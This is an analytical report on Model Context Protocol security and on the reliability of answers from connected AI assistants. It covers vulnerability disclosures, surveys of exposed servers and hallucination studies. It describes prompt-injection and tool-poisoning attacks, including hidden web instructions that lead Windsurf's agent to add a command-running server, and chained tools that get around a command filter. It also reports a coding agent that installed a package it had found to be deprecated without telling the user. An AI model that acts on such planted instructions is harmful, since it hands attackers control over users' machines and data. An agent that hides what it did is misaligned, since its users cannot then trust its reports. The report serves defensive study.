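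In a sampling request, a server could also use the `includeContext` option to ask the client to add material from that server's own connection ("thisServer") or from every connected server ("allServers"), though the client could refuse. According to Model Context Protocol's proposal for a retirement policy, the maintainers had already discouraged both values before they decided to retire sampling entirely.

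The argument about labels is reasonable, but the paper gets some of the protocol wrong. It describes sampling as a capability that servers declare, and warns that a server might use it without declaring it. In the specification, the client declares support for sampling, so a client that doesn't offer it can refuse every request. The paper also gives the version it examines as 1.0, from December 2024, although MCP versions are identified by date. The missing on-screen markers matter little in products that never supported sampling. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, the proposal to retire the feature, reports that few clients ever did.

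Sampling also matters to the NSA's criticism that MCP reverses the usual roles of client and server. In the NSA's account, a client normally asks a server for data, but under MCP the server is often the one making queries, and it may also carry out actions on a client's behalf. This is wrong as a general description, because servers ordinarily look things up and carry out actions for clients. In the invoice example, the client asked for a list of bills and the server answered, just as a website answers a browser.

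The claim holds for a small group of messages. Under earlier versions of MCP, a server could send the client a request for text from the model (called sampling), a list of the folders the server should work in, or information from the user. The maintainers called the old protocol "bidirectional". But these requests were less common than the NSA's "often" implies, since Van Gent found low adoption of sampling and the request for folders.

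The July 2026 revision removed this reversal. A server that needs something in the middle of a job now replies that it requires more input, and the client repeats its original call with the answer attached. Model Context Protocol (2026) presented the change mainly as a way to make servers more reliable and easier to run at scale. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation for its Python library, servers can still send the old kinds of request inside their replies, and the same client code handles them. A hostile server can therefore still request text from the model or a detail from the user, but only after the client calls it.

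The maintainers also deprecated sampling, so new products shouldn't adopt it. Existing products can still use it for now, but according to Model Context Protocol (2026), it could be removed as early as the first revision on or after July 28, 2027. Van Gent's main reasons were complexity and low use. Van Gent also acknowledged that sampling "creates attack surface for prompt injection and data exfiltration", which is part of what Maloyan and Namiot had argued. The proposal dates from April 14, 2026, so it wasn't a response to the NSA.

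### What the specification leaves to developers

Most of the NSA's other criticisms concern safeguards that MCP does not require. Authorization is optional. A client and a server have no standard way to tell each other what a user's role permits, such as reading records but not deleting them. The specification gives only basic guidance on logging, and many products keep almost no logs, which makes it hard to reconstruct an attack. The protocol also does not ensure that a repeated request takes effect only once. If the office manager's connector could pay bills and the connection dropped during a payment, a second attempt might pay Hartley Joinery twice unless the accounting service had guarded against it.

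MCP also relies on the connection's encryption to protect its messages and does not sign them. The NSA, writing about the November 2025 version, worried that an attacker could take over a session (a continuing exchange between one client and one server) and pose as the client. The July revision removed sessions from the protocol, so that criticism no longer applies in its original form, but an attacker who steals an access token can still pose as its owner.

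Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension to fill some of these gaps. AI companies and makers of developer tools would issue certificates listing the features a server may use. Servers would sign their messages, hosts would label any text that came from a server, and data could pass from one server to another only with the user's permission.

The certificates and signatures would do little against tool poisoning. A certificate can establish who runs a server but not whether its descriptions are safe, and a hostile server can sign a hostile description. The rules for hosts are more promising because the host usually acts in the user's interest. A host that had to ask the user before passing chats to a different server would have interrupted many attacks of this kind. Even that might have failed in the WhatsApp case, because the chats came from the WhatsApp server and left through it.

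Defenders of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) generally answer that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level," a line the NSA quotes from MCP's own documentation. This is true in that no document can make a developer obey it, but the maintainers do impose strict requirements on clients elsewhere. The specification requires a client connecting over the web to reject a tool whose markings for HTTP headers break the formatting rules, yet it only recommends giving a person the chance to refuse a tool call. The maintainers could have made that compulsory too, and a product that ignored the rule would then at least have failed to comply with the specification.

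The NSA places only part of the blame on the protocol's design. It concludes that MCP's security depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees", and several of its examples are ordinary programming mistakes.

### The dispute over starting local servers

In April 2026, OX Security published a criticism of MCP that mostly doesn't involve the model. When a connector runs on the user's machine, the host has to start it, so the host's configuration contains a command, such as one that runs a Python program. MCP's official libraries have the operating system run that command.

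OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* points out that the libraries don't check whether the command really starts an MCP server. The host gets a connection if it does and an error if it doesn't, but the command runs either way. A command to delete files, for example, would delete them before the host got the error. Anyone who controls the configuration can therefore run any command that the host has permission to run.

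This is harmless when the developer has fixed the command in advance. The danger arises when a product lets other people fill it in, and OX found several that did:

- LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications that OX says IBM owns, let visitors add local servers without logging in. OX found 915 copies of it open to the internet.
- Letta, a platform for building AI agents, offered only remote connections on its settings page. Its own servers still accepted the local kind, so the researchers altered a request on its way there and ran commands on the company's live system.
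- Flowise, another tool for building agents, had anticipated the problem and permitted only certain commands. OX got around the restriction because one of the permitted commands can itself launch others.
- Windsurf, a code editor, let its AI agent edit the configuration file. A web page with hidden instructions could make the agent add a new server, and Windsurf ran the command without any further action by the user.

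Only the Windsurf attack depended on prompt injection. In the other three, the attacker interacted directly with ordinary software, so the attack would have worked even if the model never obeyed a hostile instruction.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable, including more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers. The 150 million downloads in its title are a poor measure of the danger, because they include software that always starts the same trusted program. The company's direct findings are firmer, though they cover fewer systems. It ran commands on six live platforms and listed ten products with flaws that it rated high or critical. Three of the ten had been patched by the time it published.

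OX asked Anthropic to change the official libraries. It suggested that the libraries run only commands from a list the developer had approved, or at least make developers turn on a setting whose name warned of the danger. OX argued that a single change would protect all the many products that use the libraries, whereas reporting the flaw product by product had taken more than thirty disclosures.

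Anthropic declined and called the behavior "expected". According to OX Security, Anthropic also described the way local servers start as a secure default and said that developers were responsible for checking the input. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that "expected" is the only word Anthropic put on the record, and that it issued no statement of its own.

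The protocol's maintainers make the fullest argument for Anthropic's side. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a hostile local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". Someone who installs a malicious program has let it onto the machine, and no check in the library would make it safe. The policy adds that local connections are not a sandbox and that anyone who needs isolation must provide it. Other developers argued similarly. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, the makers of LangChain, a popular toolkit for AI applications, said that application authors must check untrusted input, and Cursor replied that its users have to accept any edit to the configuration. The commentary, which sides with OX, takes their agreement as a sign that none of these companies had thought hard enough about the threat.

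The maintainers' reasoning is sound for a user who chooses to install a hostile server. It applies less well to LangFlow, where a stranger who should never have been able to start any program supplied the command. Even there, LangFlow made the most direct mistake, because anyone could open the page that controlled which programs ran. Programming languages have long had functions that run whatever command they receive, and developers generally know not to connect them to a public form. OX's best reply is that a library for connecting AI tools doesn't look like such a function, so developers may not realize they are using one.

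The proposed remedies would help unevenly. A warning in the name of a setting would have informed developers but wouldn't have stopped an attack on a product that needed the setting switched on. A list of approved commands can fail, as Flowise's did, unless it also controls their arguments. OX Security concludes from the Flowise case that each product's own filtering isn't enough as long as the libraries will start any program. But the case also gives reason to doubt that a list of commands alone would work much better inside the libraries.

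The report prompted Smimite to audit an MCP server of his own. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, he found the report worth reading but thought that its headline covered a narrower technical finding than a casual reader might assume. In a Model Context Protocol proposal on installing local servers, the maintainers admit to a gap of roughly that narrower kind. The specification didn't address "one-click" installation, in which a client could run a command that the user had never seen.

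## The view that the danger lies in how connectors are built and run

Many of MCP's published flaws come from mistakes that programmers were making long before language models existed. For example, a program runs untrusted text as a command, fetches any address it receives, or answers requests from the internet without requiring a password. If such faults cause most of the danger, ordinary good practice should remove most of it. Developers would check input, require logins and update their libraries, and operators would limit what each program can reach.

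The protocol's maintainers lean toward this view. They state that MCP cannot enforce its own security principles, which leaves enforcement to whoever builds and runs the software. MCP's security guidance explains at length how to do this. For instance, an application with one-click installation must show the user the whole command before running it, while running local servers in a sandbox is only recommended.

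The removal of sessions in July 2026 gave developers more to do. A server that must keep information between requests, such as the contents of a half-filled shopping cart, now issues an identifier that the client sends back with the next request. If the server doesn't check who sent the identifier, anyone who guesses it can open another customer's cart. Web developers have been making and fixing this mistake for decades. Akamai, a company that sells network security, warns that critical security boundaries are now entirely up to developers.

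### Commands hidden in a sign-in address

In a command injection, a program builds an operating-system command from an outsider's text, and part of that text runs as a separate command. The usual fix is to pass the text separately from the command, as parameterized queries do for databases.

mcp-remote is a small program that lets applications built for local connectors use remote ones. When a remote server required a login, mcp-remote asked the server for the address of its sign-in page and opened that address in the user's browser. On Windows it did this through PowerShell, Microsoft's program for running typed commands. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains that a malicious server could reply with an address containing a command, which PowerShell would then run on the user's machine. On macOS and Linux the researchers could start programs but had less control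 over them. An honest server's users were at risk too if they connected without encryption, because an attacker on the same network could replace the server's reply.

The flaw, listed as CVE-2025-6514 in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. It affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and the maintainer fixed it in 0.1.16.

Fifteen months later, Pillar Security disclosed nearly the same flaw in OpenCode, an AI coding agent. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) reports that OpenCode also put the server's sign-in address into a PowerShell command, so a malicious server could run code when a developer on Windows started to sign in. Pillar proposed a severity score of 9.8. OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, fixed the flaw in version 1.18.33 but didn't request a CVE number, so vulnerability scanners won't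 flag the older versions.

Both programs opened the browser with the same free package, "open". Someone reported the package's behavior on Windows as a command-injection risk in 2023, and its developers fixed the problem in version 11, but OpenCode was still using an older release. A third program, openmcp-client, a tool for MCP developers, had a similar flaw with a score of 7.3, which its developers fixed in version 0.1.12 (Checkmarx's *CVE-2025-58062*).

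These cases are good evidence for the view. The model took no part in any of the attacks, so a model that never obeyed hostile instructions would not have prevented them, and updating a library fixed the vulnerability in OpenCode. Critics of the protocol's design can still point out that MCP's sign-in process has clients open an address that the server chose. MCP now forbids clients from opening such addresses through a command shell such as PowerShell. It also requires them to check that the address is an ordinary web address, but the attack on OpenCode used one, so that check alone wouldn't have protected its users.

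Anomaly did not issue an advisory because, it said, servers a user adds are "outside our trust boundary". The maintainers make a similar argument about local servers, but it is weaker for remote ones. Someone who adds a remote server has agreed to exchange messages with it, but may not expect it to run anything on their laptop. A server that was safe when the user added it can also get a new owner later.

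### Missing and broken logins

MCP Inspector, a tool that developers use to test servers, consists of a web page and a helper program that starts servers on the developer's machine. The helper didn't check who was sending it requests, so a malicious website open in the developer's browser could make it run any command the attacker chose. The fix for this critical flaw, CVE-2025-49596, made the helper require a secret token and check where each request came from.

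Until version 1.13.0, LangFlow, one of the products in OX Security's dispute with Anthropic, came with auto-login switched on, so any visitor who sent a request to the right address received an administrator's session. An earlier fix had shortened these sessions, but strangers could still get one. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes how an attacker could then use LangFlow's MCP interface to list its tools, add Python code to a workflow and run it on the server.

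IBM disclosed the login flaw (CVE-2026-93680) and the code-execution flaw (CVE-2026-110186) in October 2026, and both scored 9.8. Version 1.13.0 switches auto-login off by default. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection* describes an earlier case in another part of the product, where strangers could exploit a faulty restriction on Python code because auto-login, then on by default, gave them an account.

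By early November nobody had publicly confirmed an attack through the October flaws, but Trent notes that criminals had used an earlier LangFlow flaw, also a missing login, in ransomware campaigns. Those campaigns did more serious harm than the known prompt injections against connected assistants. Criminals have little reason to use prompt injection when they can get in without a password.

### Addresses that a connector should not fetch

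In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a program fetch an address that the attacker can't reach directly. Suppose the office manager's firm runs a connector that summarizes web pages. If the connector accepts any address, an attacker could have it open a payroll page available only inside the firm's network. On a rented cloud machine, the usual target is the metadata service, an internal address that can supply credentials to programs running on the machine.

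Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported in October that Google, JPMorgan Chase, France's digital directorate DINUM, the database company Weaviate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had all fixed this flaw in their MCP servers. Google's flaw, CVE-2026-14540, had a severity score of 8.0. Its server for querying databases didn't check the IP address behind a request or restrict where redirects could lead. Google added lists of allowed and blocked addresses, and a guard against domain names that point to a safe address during the check and an internal one afterward. JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched content, and only one checked the address against an approved list. The bank's security team deployed a fix for the medium-severity flaw.

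The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported all five. He had argued in May that the cause was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code would make the same mistake. In a draft submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, he blames a specification that "does not include normative security requirements". This overstates the problem, since the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has binding rules on tokens, for example. His criticism is better supported for this flaw, because MCP's advice on SSRF concentrates on clients and sign-in servers, not on tools that fetch pages.

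Mohiuddin's five cases fit both the structural explanation and a simpler one, that programmers often forget to check addresses. He was looking for this flaw, so finding it in several places doesn't show that MCP makes it more common. The JPMorgan case is slight evidence against his explanation. The bank had adapted its server from an Amazon project that never fetched an address supplied by the caller, so a developer could build the same kind of connector under the same protocol without the flaw.

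A malicious remote server can also trick a client into requesting internal addresses during sign-in, because the client asks the server where to find its sign-in details and then fetches the addresses in the reply. This matters most when the client runs in a company's data center, because its requests then come from inside that network. The Model Context Protocol requires such clients to consider the risk but only recommends specific defenses, such as blocking internal addresses and checking every redirect.

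The client's version of the attack doesn't involve the model, but in the server's version the model may deliver the internal address. An attacker who can't call a private connector could plant an instruction in a document and hope that the model passes the address to the connector. A proper check in the server would stop the request whether or not the address came from the model.

### Malicious and abandoned connectors

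A connector's code can be harmful even if it contains no mistakes. In September 2025, researchers found that postmark-mcp, a package for sending email through the mail service Postmark, secretly copied users' messages to an outside address. Its publisher, who had no connection with Postmark, had first released a series of harmless versions. Comparing tool descriptions before and after the harmful update wouldn't necessarily have revealed the change, because it was in the code.

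Software developers know this problem from other public packages, and it can occur without MCP. OSV's *MAL-2026-10495* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a package for OpenCode users that gave a stranger remote control of their coding environment. The usual defense is to pin a package to an exact version and review each update before accepting it.

Abandoned packages are a less visible problem. When a developer asks a coding agent to set up a connector for GitHub, the agent may choose an obsolete package that it remembers from training. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports on a Glow Labs study of real coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an obsolete server. In 98% of those sessions, the package name appeared to come from the model's training data. In the rest, the user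 had asked for the old package by name.

Glow looked only at sessions involving an obsolete server, so the 98% doesn't measure how often agents choose one. Since July 2025, users and automated systems had made more than 17.3 million downloads of the packages Glow counted, which gives some idea of the scale.

Glow found four high-severity flaws in these servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. A prompt injection can make the agent start another program, although the developer approved only browsing. The maintainers had archived the server in May 2025, so they closed Glow's report and will not fix the flaw. Glow had seen no attacks that used the flaw.

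Unmaintained software is a familiar problem, but here the model selects it. Checking a package's status before installation isn't always enough. In one session, the agent's check showed that the package was deprecated, but the agent installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. Glow researcher Nadav Claude Cohen told Zorz that developers of coding agents could block obsolete servers, but that every developer would have to do so.

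### What surveys of deployed servers found

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the best count of servers without authentication in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They took 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines and sent each one MCP's opening message. They identified 7,973 live servers this way, and a manual check of 100 found one false positive. Of the live servers, 40.55% offered their tools without any authentication, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

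Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations and seemed to hold nothing sensitive. One exception was a customer database that a company had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. So 40% is a fair estimate of how many servers are open, but the share leaking valuable data is probably much lower. Among the servers that did require a login, all 119 OAuth servers that the researchers could test fully had at least one flaw in the sign-in process.

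In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) found that 91.8% of 414 servers tested in July 2026 lacked OAuth, though many of them used fixed tokens or keys instead. The one round of scanning that counted servers whose tools needed no credentials found 106 among 464, or about 23%. The tests left out servers that rejected every attempt to communicate with them, so the sample probably leans toward less protected ones.

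Padilla argues that the missing logins result from MCP's defaults rather than individual carelessness. MCP began with local connections, where the operating system provides some protection, and a developer who follows the easiest route to a remote server gets a server without authentication. A smaller survey, *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026), also suggests that defaults matter. Sohail tried to connect to 179 servers and reached 76. Of the 56 hosted by Smithery, a company that puts a login in front of its customers' servers, 53 required authentication and none was open. Of the 20 hosted elsewhere, seven were open. Developers who choose Smithery may already be more careful, but a hosting company can evidently supply a login that the protocol leaves optional.

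Surveys of other flaws are harder to compare because they count different things. Padilla's tests flagged command injection on 38 of the 414 servers (about 9%) and SSRF on 29 (about 7%). These are estimates from automated signals, and Padilla, working alone, confirmed 68 vulnerabilities by hand. The evidence for one published SSRF case is a delay of 11.9 seconds when the server was asked to fetch the cloud metadata address, compared with 0.3 seconds normally. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but a blocked connection can also be slow, so it doesn't establish that an attacker could have obtained credentials. Forkast reports second-hand that a BlueRock Security scan found 36.7% of servers "potentially" vulnerable to SSRF.

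Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, examined source code instead of live servers. Their program used a language model to trace how data moved through 10,121 servers and produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws. The researchers then sampled 100 servers, tried to reproduce all 150 reports about them in a sandbox, and succeeded with 124 (83%). The result supports the claim that ordinary flaws are common, though the 27,123 reports include repeats, and the researchers don't present that total as a count of separate vulnerabilities.

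Some of these flaws are in the best-known servers. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for tools that could read files outside their stated purpose. Anthropic's own server for Git, the program that tracks changes to code, had a tool for adding files to the next saved version of a project. An attacker who could influence which file the model chose could make it add one from elsewhere on the computer, such as a password file, and a second tool would then display the contents. Requiring approval for the call didn't prevent this, because the server ran with all of the user's permissions.

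Huang and colleagues confirmed 150 flaws of this general type, and a sandbox contained every one while still letting the tool do its normal work. That is encouraging for anyone who favors familiar remedies, but it doesn't show how often a sandbox would fail, because the researchers counted a flaw only if a sandbox could contain it without disrupting the tool.

### How much of OWASP's list is familiar

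OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its list of common web vulnerabilities, has drawn up a beta top ten list of MCP security risks. Most of the categories have close equivalents in older software.

| Category in OWASP's list | Older equivalent |
|---|---|
| Exposed tokens and secrets | Passwords left in code or logs |
| Permissions that grow over time | Accounts with more access than they need |
| Tool poisoning | None that is close |
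| Tampered packages | The same problem in other public packages |
| Command injection | The same flaw in web applications |
| Prompt injection | SQL injection, but without its fix |
| Weak authentication and authorization | The same flaw in any online service |
| Missing logs | The same gap in any online service |
| Unapproved "shadow" servers | Software that staff run without the IT department's knowledge |
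| Context shared too widely | Partly, data from one user's session appearing in another's |

By this count, seven of the ten are ordinary faults. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, counts eight, reasoning that only two categories concern text that the agent reads. Eight seems slightly too high, because OWASP's last category includes material from one task reaching the model during another. The boundary between ordinary faults and those involving the model is also unclear. OWASP's command injection category includes cases in which an agent builds the command from untrusted text, so the model may contribute to a fault that otherwise looks familiar.

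Either count gives the view only limited support. OWASP could have changed the proportion by splitting prompt injection into four categories or merging several of the infrastructure faults, and the danger would have been the same.

### What perfect servers would leave unsolved

If every honest developer wrote a flawless server and every operator put it behind a proper login, the SSRF flaws at Google and JPMorgan would be gone, along with the open access to LangFlow and the file-reading flaw in Anthropic's Git server. The flaws in mcp-remote and OpenCode were on the client side, so they would remain unless the clients were flawless too.

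The attack through GitHub's server didn't rely on a bug in the server, so it would still work with a token that grants broad access. The hostile invoice would also get through, because a correctly working accounting connector has to return the supplier's note as written. Some servers could filter out suspicious text, but a filter that removed every instruction would also remove legitimate ones such as "please pay by Friday".

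Better programming by honest developers wouldn't stop others from publishing malicious servers. The code that copied emails in postmark-mcp and the poisoned descriptions in Invariant Labs' experiments both worked as intended. Careful operators can avoid some malicious servers, but only if they recognize them.

Connectors that are harmless individually can also be dangerous together. Zha and colleagues give the example of a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones. An attacker can use the first tool to save a blocked command in a file and the second to run the file. In their sample of 100 servers, the researchers confirmed 19 flaws, across nine servers, that an attacker could exploit only by using tools in sequence. None of the 19 attacks worked when the researchers tried the last tool in each sequence alone.

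They conclude that securing each tool separately isn't enough. This is a sound warning to reviewers, but it doesn't quite show that better programming would fail. In another of their cases, an agent could open an attacker's website, click its upload button and send it a private file from the user's computer. The vendor first said the report was outside the project's security scope, then fixed the problem about two weeks later by changing how the upload tool handled file locations. One developer had written all three tools and could stop the attack by changing one of them.

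Zha and colleagues studied only sequences within a single server. A sequence spanning two companies' servers would be harder to repair, because the developers might not know about each other's tools.

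## Whether connected data makes answers more reliable

Even with flawless servers and honest suppliers, the office manager could still get a wrong answer about the unpaid invoices. Companies that build connectors expect them to improve answers. Anthropic said in its launch post for MCP that the protocol's aim was better and more relevant responses. A connector lets the model work from the firm's real figures when the manager asks about unpaid invoices, whereas without one it can only decline to answer or make something up.

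The argument that connected data makes answers more reliable is hard to dispute for private data, because a model can't answer properly without the connection. It is weaker for questions that a model can often answer from its training. A connection also adds steps, each of which can fail.

### What developers' error rates cover

The cleanest way to test the effect of tools is to give one model the same questions with and without them. Data Science Dojo reports that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 60.9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from specialists in many fields, correctly without tools and 65.0% with them. Tools therefore reduced its wrong answers by about a tenth. The exam rewards reasoning more than looking things up, so it probably understates how much a connector helps with a question about this week's invoices. It also doesn't measure how often a model misreports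 a document it has been given.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the safety report for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, distinguishes factual hallucinations from input hallucinations, which concern the material a model has received. Anthropic deliberately ran the factual tests without search or tools. A model that does well on these tests may still misread data it is given, such as a spreadsheet.

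OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 come closer to everyday use because the prompts imitated real ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader with web access checked the answers for mistakes. Aigazine reports that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. For GPT-5, the figures were 1.1% and 7.3%. GPT-5.1, released between them, did worse than both, with 1.5% and 8.8%.

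The two rates differ so much because an answer usually makes several claims. If each claim had a 0.8% chance of being wrong and errors were independent, between 5% and 6% of answers with seven claims would contain at least one error. At the same rate, a summary of thirty invoices with one claim per invoice would contain an error about one time in five.

Newer models seem to do better, though the published figures are hard to combine. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's claim in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in medicine, law and finance. A relative reduction doesn't show how many errors remain. *GPT-6 Astra Review*, a blog post, reports that Astra's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%, and says that a 4% rate of confident wrong answers could still ruin an unsupervised product. Rates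 from different tests aren't comparable, so Astra's 4.2% doesn't mean that it errs more often than GPT-5.2.

A connected assistant also needs to say when it can't answer, because requests for data sometimes fail. If the accounting service doesn't respond, a less cautious model may guess at the missing data instead of telling the manager. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic also reports that its later model Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions it must answer from memory, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

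### Where the remaining errors arise

Even if the accounting service responds, the data it returns may be wrong or incomplete. A clerk may have entered the caterer's bill twice, or the service may have returned only the first fifty unpaid invoices because it requires a second request for the rest. The model's answer can then match the data it received exactly and still mislead the manager.

An empty result is especially hard to interpret, because it can mean either that no bills are outstanding or that the access token doesn't let the model see them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of failures in one long-running personal assistant, describes a backup that failed for sixty days. Some diagnostic programs Wu ran returned nothing because the operating system had silently denied them access, and the diagnosis recorded the blank output as normal.

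The model can also misreport correct data. It might omit a bill, swap two due dates, or take Hartley Joinery's note about the second visit to mean that the firm has already paid.

The model may also send the wrong query. If it searches for overdue invoices when the manager wanted unpaid ones, the server returns an accurate list that leaves out unpaid invoices that aren't due yet. This mistake is hard to spot from the reply because every figure in it is correct. Coding agents that install abandoned servers from memory make a similar mistake earlier, when choosing which server to use.

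Some invented numbers show how these errors combine. If the data are right 95% of the time and the model reports them faithfully 97% of the time, about 92% of answers will be correct:

0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.92

If the model also has a 98% chance of choosing the right tool and arguments, the result falls to about 90%. A better model would raise the second and third figures, but the data would still limit even a perfect model to 95%.

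Longer tasks are more likely to include a mistake. An agent that completes each step correctly 97% of the time has about a 74% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74). To raise that chance to 95%, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the job. But agents sometimes notice an odd result and try again. An agent that caught and repaired half of its mistakes would have an effective success rate of 98.5% per step and finish about 86% of ten-step jobs. Errors may also cluster, for instance when one garbled document causes several, and then they ruin fewer jobs than the formula predicts. However, the 97% success rate per step may decline during a long job as old results and error messages pile up in the context.

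### Journalists' tests of news assistants

The most extensive independent evidence is about news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) describes a study that the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them (DW, 2025).

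They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, a figure that includes more than factual errors. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included claims that the cited page didn't support and answers that cited nothing. Significant accuracy problems, including misquotation, affected 20%. Gemini raised the total, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, while the other three products averaged about 34%.

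The results by question are more informative about connected data. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The EBU found that assistants struggled most with fast-moving stories, detailed information and disputed opinions. Access to current data ought to help most with fast-moving stories, but a search can return reports from several days, and the assistant has to recognize which figure is the latest. The EBU names outdated information as one of the major accuracy problems.

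A single answer could contain several errors. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as news and altered a quotation from it. Its link for the segment led to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information. A link is therefore weak evidence that a source supports the claim beside it. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

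The assistants had improved since a similar test the BBC ran a few months earlier. Among the answers the BBC collected, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The assistants also refused fewer questions, only 17 of 3,113 (0.5%), compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. The EBU took this as a sign that they were more willing to answer whether or not they could do it well.

The study has no comparison group of assistants working from memory, so it can't show whether search made the answers better or worse. Assistants were also asked to use one broadcaster's material, which may have led them to cite that broadcaster even when it had little on the subject. The products tested are now eighteen months old, and today's assistants probably do better, though by an unknown margin. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced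 Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results in July 2026.

### Tests that supply the document or the tool

A news assistant has to find its own sources, so a poor answer may result from a poor search. Other tests give the model the right material. One such test, CorpFin v2 from the testing company Vals AI, asks questions about long corporate credit agreements. Claude Fable 5 scored 71.83%, the best result at its release in June 2026, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5*.

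The best model of that month therefore got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, even with the contract available to it. Not all of those errors came from misreporting the text, because a model can quote a clause correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. That is an easy mistake to make with questions about credit agreements. Listing unpaid invoices is much easier, so the manager should expect fewer mistakes. Asking whether the firm could withhold payment under its contract with the joiner would be closer to what the test measured.

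OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks by operating a computer. Astra scored 72.6%, taking about 40 minutes per task, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. Finding the right button on a screen is harder than filling in the named arguments of an MCP call, so these scores don't transfer directly to connectors. They do suggest that an agent can be very reliable at each step and still fail many long tasks. If the score is the share of tasks completed, and a task takes fifty steps, then 72.6% corresponds to a success rate of about 99.4% per step.

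### Error messages reported as news

Benchmarks usually supply clean inputs, while a working system also feeds its model whatever its own programs produce. The assistant Wu studied runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner digests and alerts through WhatsApp and Discord. Between April and June 2026, Wu documented 22 failures that the system's automatic checks had missed at first. In four of them, the assistant gave its user fabricated information.

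In the most elaborate case, a nightly job searched about 290 notes for common themes. A malformed character in one note broke a request to the model and produced an error message. A logging fault then saved error messages where the next step expected its input. The model, instructed to find themes, wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The assistant delivered this to the user as a routine digest. The key fix was a single operator that sent diagnostic messages to a separate channel.

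In another case, the system saved one of its own alerts in the chat history as an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question, and the model replied with instructions to change a security setting on the computer. Some weeks later, the advice proved relevant to a real fault elsewhere in the system. Wu reasonably still counts the advice as a fabrication, because the model had no grounds for it at the time.

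A third fabrication resulted from accurate information. A job gave the model a list of the day's research papers as background, without explaining what the list was for. The model inferred that the user's own software was part of the news and announced a public release that had not happened.

In three of the four cases, the model behaved exactly as trained and the system had given it polluted context, meaning text that didn't belong there or lacked a label. Wu argues that this is true of all four, but in the fourth the call to the model failed and an ordinary script ran instead. The script output leftover headings as a weekly review and recorded that a model had written them. Wu acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that this fabrication required no model.

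The three remaining cases still change where to look for a remedy. Nobody had attacked the assistant, and a model that remembered facts better would have seen the same error messages. A more skeptical model might have noticed a problem, but it was more dependable to keep the wrong text out of the context or label its origin. In one job, the fabricated patterns that Wu targeted fell by 53% to 92% after such changes, which also included stricter instructions to the model.

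The same thing could happen over MCP, because the specification recommends passing a failed call's error text to the model. The protocol has a field that marks such a result as an error, but the conditions that led to the imaginary crisis would recur if a host dropped that field or a server returned an error page as an ordinary result.

About 70% of the failures were found because a person noticed something odd in the assistant's output, while the system's 4,286 automated tests mostly kept passing. Wu's evidence comes from one system with one operator, who classified the failures with help from Claude, and it includes only failures that somebody eventually noticed. The four fabrications among the 22 incidents therefore can't be used to estimate how often connected assistants invent things.

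### How a false belief becomes an act

A digest about an imaginary crisis mostly wastes the reader's time, but the same kind of mistake can cost money when the assistant is able to pay bills.

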